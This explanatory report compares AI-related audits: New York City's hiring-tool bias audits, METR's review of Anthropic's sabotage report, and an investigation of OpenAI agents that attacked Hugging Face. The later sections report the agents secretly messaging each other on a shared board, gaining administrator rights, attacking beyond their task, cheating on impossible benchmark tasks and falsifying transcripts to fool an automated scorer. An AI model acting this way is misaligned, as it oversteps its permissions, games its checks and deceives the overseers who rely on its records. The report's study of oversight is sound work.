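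*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 published audits and found that this problem was common. When it allowed for missing demographic data, it found that many of the tools could have violated the four-fifths rule.

They also criticise the measure for tools that give scores. The auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample median, but few employers interview half of their applicants. If 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. The employer might then interview only the top 100, of whom 80 are men and 20 are women. The selection rates would be 8% and 2%, for a ratio of 0.25, but the published audit would not show this disparity.

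### Why a missing audit proves nothing

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to measure how many employers were obeying the law. About five months after it took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%).

These figures do not show that the other 95% broke the law. Under the city's rules, a tool falls within the law only if the employer does one of three things with its output:

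- relies on it alone;
- gives it more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

Two employers can therefore use identical software and have different duties. An employer that ranks applicants by the software's score and interviews the top twenty needs an audit, but one that counts the same score for 30% of its decision and an interview for 40% does not. The weights are internal, and each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has judged its tool to be out of scope, is still looking for an auditor, or chose not to publish an unflattering audit.

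Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count the employers that had complied but not those that hadn't. The claim that a silent employer obeyed the law is undecidable, in the terms Zhao and colleagues use for claims about agents, because the record that would settle it is the employer's own account of how it makes decisions.

Employers also have a reason not to publish. A company that publishes a low impact ratio gives potential claimants evidence they could not otherwise get, and a discrimination case can cost much more than the largest fine for a single violation, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. Of the 386 impact ratios in the study's 13 different audit reports, 96% were above 0.8. Software vendors may already have adjusted their products to meet the four-fifths rule, or employers may have withheld worse results, and the published audits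 are not enough to tell which.

Later searches found more audits, but not many. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that had appeared by early November 2024. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Much of that software includes some automated scoring, though nobody knows how much of it meets the city's definition.

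Finding even these reports took hundreds of hours, because the city keeps no public register and employers post them in different parts of their websites. Some employers or auditors replaced each old audit with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers could check their data against it, so they excluded it. Without the earlier audits, a regulator would often be unable to tell whether a tool had improved from one year to the next.

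Most employers rent these tools from vendors, and the law places its duties on the employer. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's system or training data. They can count how many people passed but may be unable to find out why.

### How well the city checked

The New York State Comptroller examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper's account of the findings, reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. DCWP had not used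 its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems involved, among other things, the quality of the audits, their data, the auditors' independence and where the employers had posted the results. Their firm, DCI, sells audits of this kind and would benefit from stricter enforcement. They also report that researchers compiled the list of 32 from companies that had published an audit. Both reviews therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply, and could not assess those that had published nothing.

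For the rest, the city relied on complaints but received few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools went to the wrong place, and one caller was told to complain to the employer in question. Applicants would also struggle to know whether they had grounds to complain, since the employer decides whether the law applies and is often the only one who knows how it used the score.

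DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to create a process for finding violations without a complaint, to research why complaints were so rare, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. DCWP said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would be unlikely to see any because it loses most complaints and does not look at silent employers. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the city no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller found that the law allows such investigations and that the city rarely conducted them.

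The city could fix much of this without changing the formula. It could require every large employer to file a yearly statement listing its hiring software and, for each product it considers out of scope, how much weight the output carries in decisions. An inspector could then prove a violation if a statement were false, and anyone could see if one were missing. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central repository, standard formats and rules for preserving old audits, which would make such statements easier to check.

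### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage, together with an independent review by METR. The report examined the risk that a model would act against its developer's intentions in a way that contributed to a later catastrophe. It focused on Claude Opus 4 and concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible. METR's reviewers agreed with that conclusion but disagreed with parts of the argument for it. They had read the unredacted report, so they could consider whether the passages missing from the public version affected the argument.

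Like similar claims in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, "very low" has no decision rule, so METR could offer only an expert opinion on the reasoning, much as a referee does for a scientific journal. Such an opinion is useful, particularly when a reviewer accepts a conclusion but rejects some of the steps, because readers learn which parts of the argument they can rely on.

But a reviewer can assess an argument without checking its facts. Suppose a developer argues that its model could not sabotage the company's software because a monitor reads every change the model makes. A reviewer can judge whether such a monitor would be good enough, but someone has to compare the monitor's log with the software's change history to find out whether it really read every change.

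### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In August 2026, METR's three investigators worked with raw records to study how OpenAI's agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Two were METR staff and the third came from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions at the start, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. These are questions of fact, which transcripts can help to answer. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern and how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

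The investigators planned a single two-day visit but made three because the records arrived in stages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, so the two main kinds of record were the board and the transcripts of individual agents.

| Visit | Records available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts and 150,000 board entries at first. About 200 more transcripts followed, and the full set of 1.2 million entries came late on the last day. | Nothing with confidence, because they did not know what was missing |
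| 5–6 August | Around 285 transcripts and the full set of board entries | The transcripts covered only a minority of the activity |
| 15–16 August | Around 1,300 transcripts and the full set of board entries | The records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board |

After the first visit, METR asked for broader data but offered to continue without it if the report could state the gap. OpenAI chose to continue because assembling everything would have taken substantial extra time. On the second visit, the investigators measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators found three of the agents that had written them in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. It then collected a much larger set of transcripts, using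 a simple search for any agent that had used the board.

The investigators repeated their test on the new set with another 100 messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them. For six more, they identified the agent but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. They could not trace the last one. With one untraced message in 100, agents outside the set could still have written up to about 5% of all the messages, at 95% confidence.

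This is the test financial auditors use for completeness, and it gave the investigators a figure that few evaluation reports have. It could not detect an agent that took part without writing to the board. Both records also came from OpenAI, which extracted the data and attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators could ask for more data but could not retrieve it themselves. They could check at least one point against an outside record, because Hugging Face reported cutting off the agents' access on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

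### Falsified transcripts and a model nobody could run

Some of the agents had altered the evidence. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and they looked for ways to make the transcripts misrepresent what they had done. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, in which an agent had succeeded in falsifying some parts. Every case it found was a small and obvious experiment. The investigators searched for larger or subtler falsifications and found none. They argue that if agents had managed any, some moderately sophisticated cases should have turned up too.

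That argument is reasonable, but the search was fallible. An earlier sweep for deception had missed the falsifications, and the investigators found them only on their third visit. Readers in the Hearsay experiments also missed many well-made alterations. The board entries are also open to doubt, because OpenAI collected them on 20 July, and by then, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored them. METR thinks it unlikely that agents materially changed the board but says it cannot rule this out.

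About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented re-performance. One of the seven questions was whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. According to METR, it had, because an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be beaten in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. The most direct test would be to run the same model only on solvable tasks and count how many agents still cheated. Nobody outside OpenAI could do that, so the answer relies on reading what the agents wrote.

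Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also made up about 5% of the agents in the incident. The model wrote well over a thousand pages. It missed a large amount of data for one chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, so its first summary of one malicious act left out that the act was deceptive. The investigators checked what they could by hand but had to rely on the model for much of the rest, and they say they might not have noticed if it had lied.

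A second team could reduce this problem by re-reading a random sample of transcripts with another developer's model. OpenAI would have to let that model run on OpenAI's premises or in a secure enclave.

### Which conclusions held up

The findings differ in how much these limits damage them.

| Finding | Main evidence | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files | The board itself | Well, since missing records could only raise the figures |
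| About 700 agents joined the attack | An AI model's classification of the transcripts | Fairly well as a rough figure, since a modest error rate would still leave hundreds |
| Agents knew that the attack was outside their task | Their written reasoning | Well for the agents quoted, less so as a statement about all of them |
| They mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers | Their reasoning and their messages to one another | Plausible, if what they wrote reflects why they acted |
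| No agent tried to alert a person | A search of all the transcripts, which found three to six agents that considered it | Less certain, because a search can miss things and some records are incomplete |
| Agents rarely tried to deceive people | AI searches for deception | Least certain, because the search tool had missed deception before |

As with the claims about emails, it was easier to show that something had happened than that it had not. METR therefore states as fact that agents cooperated on a large scale, but writes that its scans "cannot rule out" stronger examples of deception.

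### Redactions, scope and OpenAI's own account

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. In return, METR could state at the top whether the removals mattered, and it wrote there that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the text points out. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets so readers could tell the paraphrases from the quotations. OpenAI also withheld some details of the main model's training and of how METR had estimated the amount of lost activity.

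Readers have to trust METR's judgement of what the redactions hide, but METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says these considerations affected its judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR took no fee, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

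OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI also drew partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two reports is not independent confirmation. On other matters, readers have only OpenAI's word. At Black Hat, a security conference, the company said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that agents continued to compromise its own infrastructure after 13 July. Both fell outside the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI chose those dates because, it said, a model first gained administrator access to its package repository on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July.

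One fair objection is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, set the scope and excluded both the likely origin of the behaviour and its consequences for OpenAI. Apollo Research makes a related point in its case for embedded evaluators. But the narrow scope let three people answer seven questions about a few days in July to a useful standard in six days, which they could not have done for several months of training. The objection is stronger when someone cites the investigation as evidence that OpenAI now has the problem under control, because METR did not examine that.

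The investigators also had access that outsiders seldom get, including raw reasoning and long conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. The AI Assurance Levels place interviews across a company's departments at the second level, but METR's interviews covered a single incident.

### How rare independent auditors are

Published work on AI auditing suggests that outside investigators rarely have this much evidence. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews the literature on audits that look beyond a model to the system around it. Such an audit might check whether a hospital's software garbles patient records before they reach a diagnostic model, or examine how doctors use the model's advice. The researchers screened 4,259 documents and found 58 that qualified.

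The researchers compared these 58 documents with audits in aerospace, where they identify three conditions: an independent, external auditor, a traceable process that follows a recognised standard, and tests at the same level as the risk, so that faults of the whole system are tested for on the whole system. The documents more or less had to meet the last condition, because the researchers had selected them for it. Most lacked an external, independent auditor. Nearly three-quarters took an internal approach, and more than half did not specify who the auditor was. In about two-thirds, several people shared the auditing, often including the system's developers. Fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification.

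Developers and managers end up auditing their own systems partly because they are the ones with access to the data and the model. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed including outside vendors in the audit, although a system built on a vendor's model can fail because the vendor changed something. The researchers also found audits that claimed to examine a system but measured only the model. An audit of software for recognising skin cancer, for example, reported figures such as the share of cancers the model caught, which don't measure what happens when a doctor relies on it.

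The review is better evidence about research than about commercial practice. Nearly two-thirds of the documents proposed a method instead of applying one, and a proposal may have no reason to name an auditor. Davis and colleagues focused on academic databases, and their searches date from November 2024, so they missed later work, including METR's at OpenAI. They also excluded documents that dealt only with models, the focus of most frontier evaluations. Still, they conclude that most of what they read resembled evaluation more than audit. The three cases here also met the conditions for an audit only in part.

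| Condition | New York's bias audits | METR's review of Anthropic's report | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable claim | The impact ratio is checkable. Whether an employer needs an audit is not, because the employer decides. | No. "Very low" risk has no decision rule. | In part. The parties fixed seven factual questions in advance, without decision rules. |
| Identified system | In part. Some reports omit the period their data covers, and new audits overwrite old ones. | Yes, mainly Claude Opus 4 | Yes, but nobody outside OpenAI could run the main model again |
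| Trace links | From each ratio to the published counts, where the report gives them | From the conclusion to the steps of the argument | From sampled messages to the agents that wrote them, in 99 of 100 cases |
| Complete records | No. Silent employers are invisible, and applicants' sex or race is often missing. | Outside the review, which assessed an argument | Measured, at a bit over 90% of activity on the board |
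| Sufficient access | Enough to count who passed, often too little to explain why | Enough to judge the reasoning, too little to confirm every fact behind it | Enough to establish what many agents did, too little to test whether they would do it again |
| Independent auditor | No financial stake allowed, but the employer chooses and pays | An outside body working with the company's cooperation | Unpaid, but OpenAI issued the invitation, set the dates and could redact |
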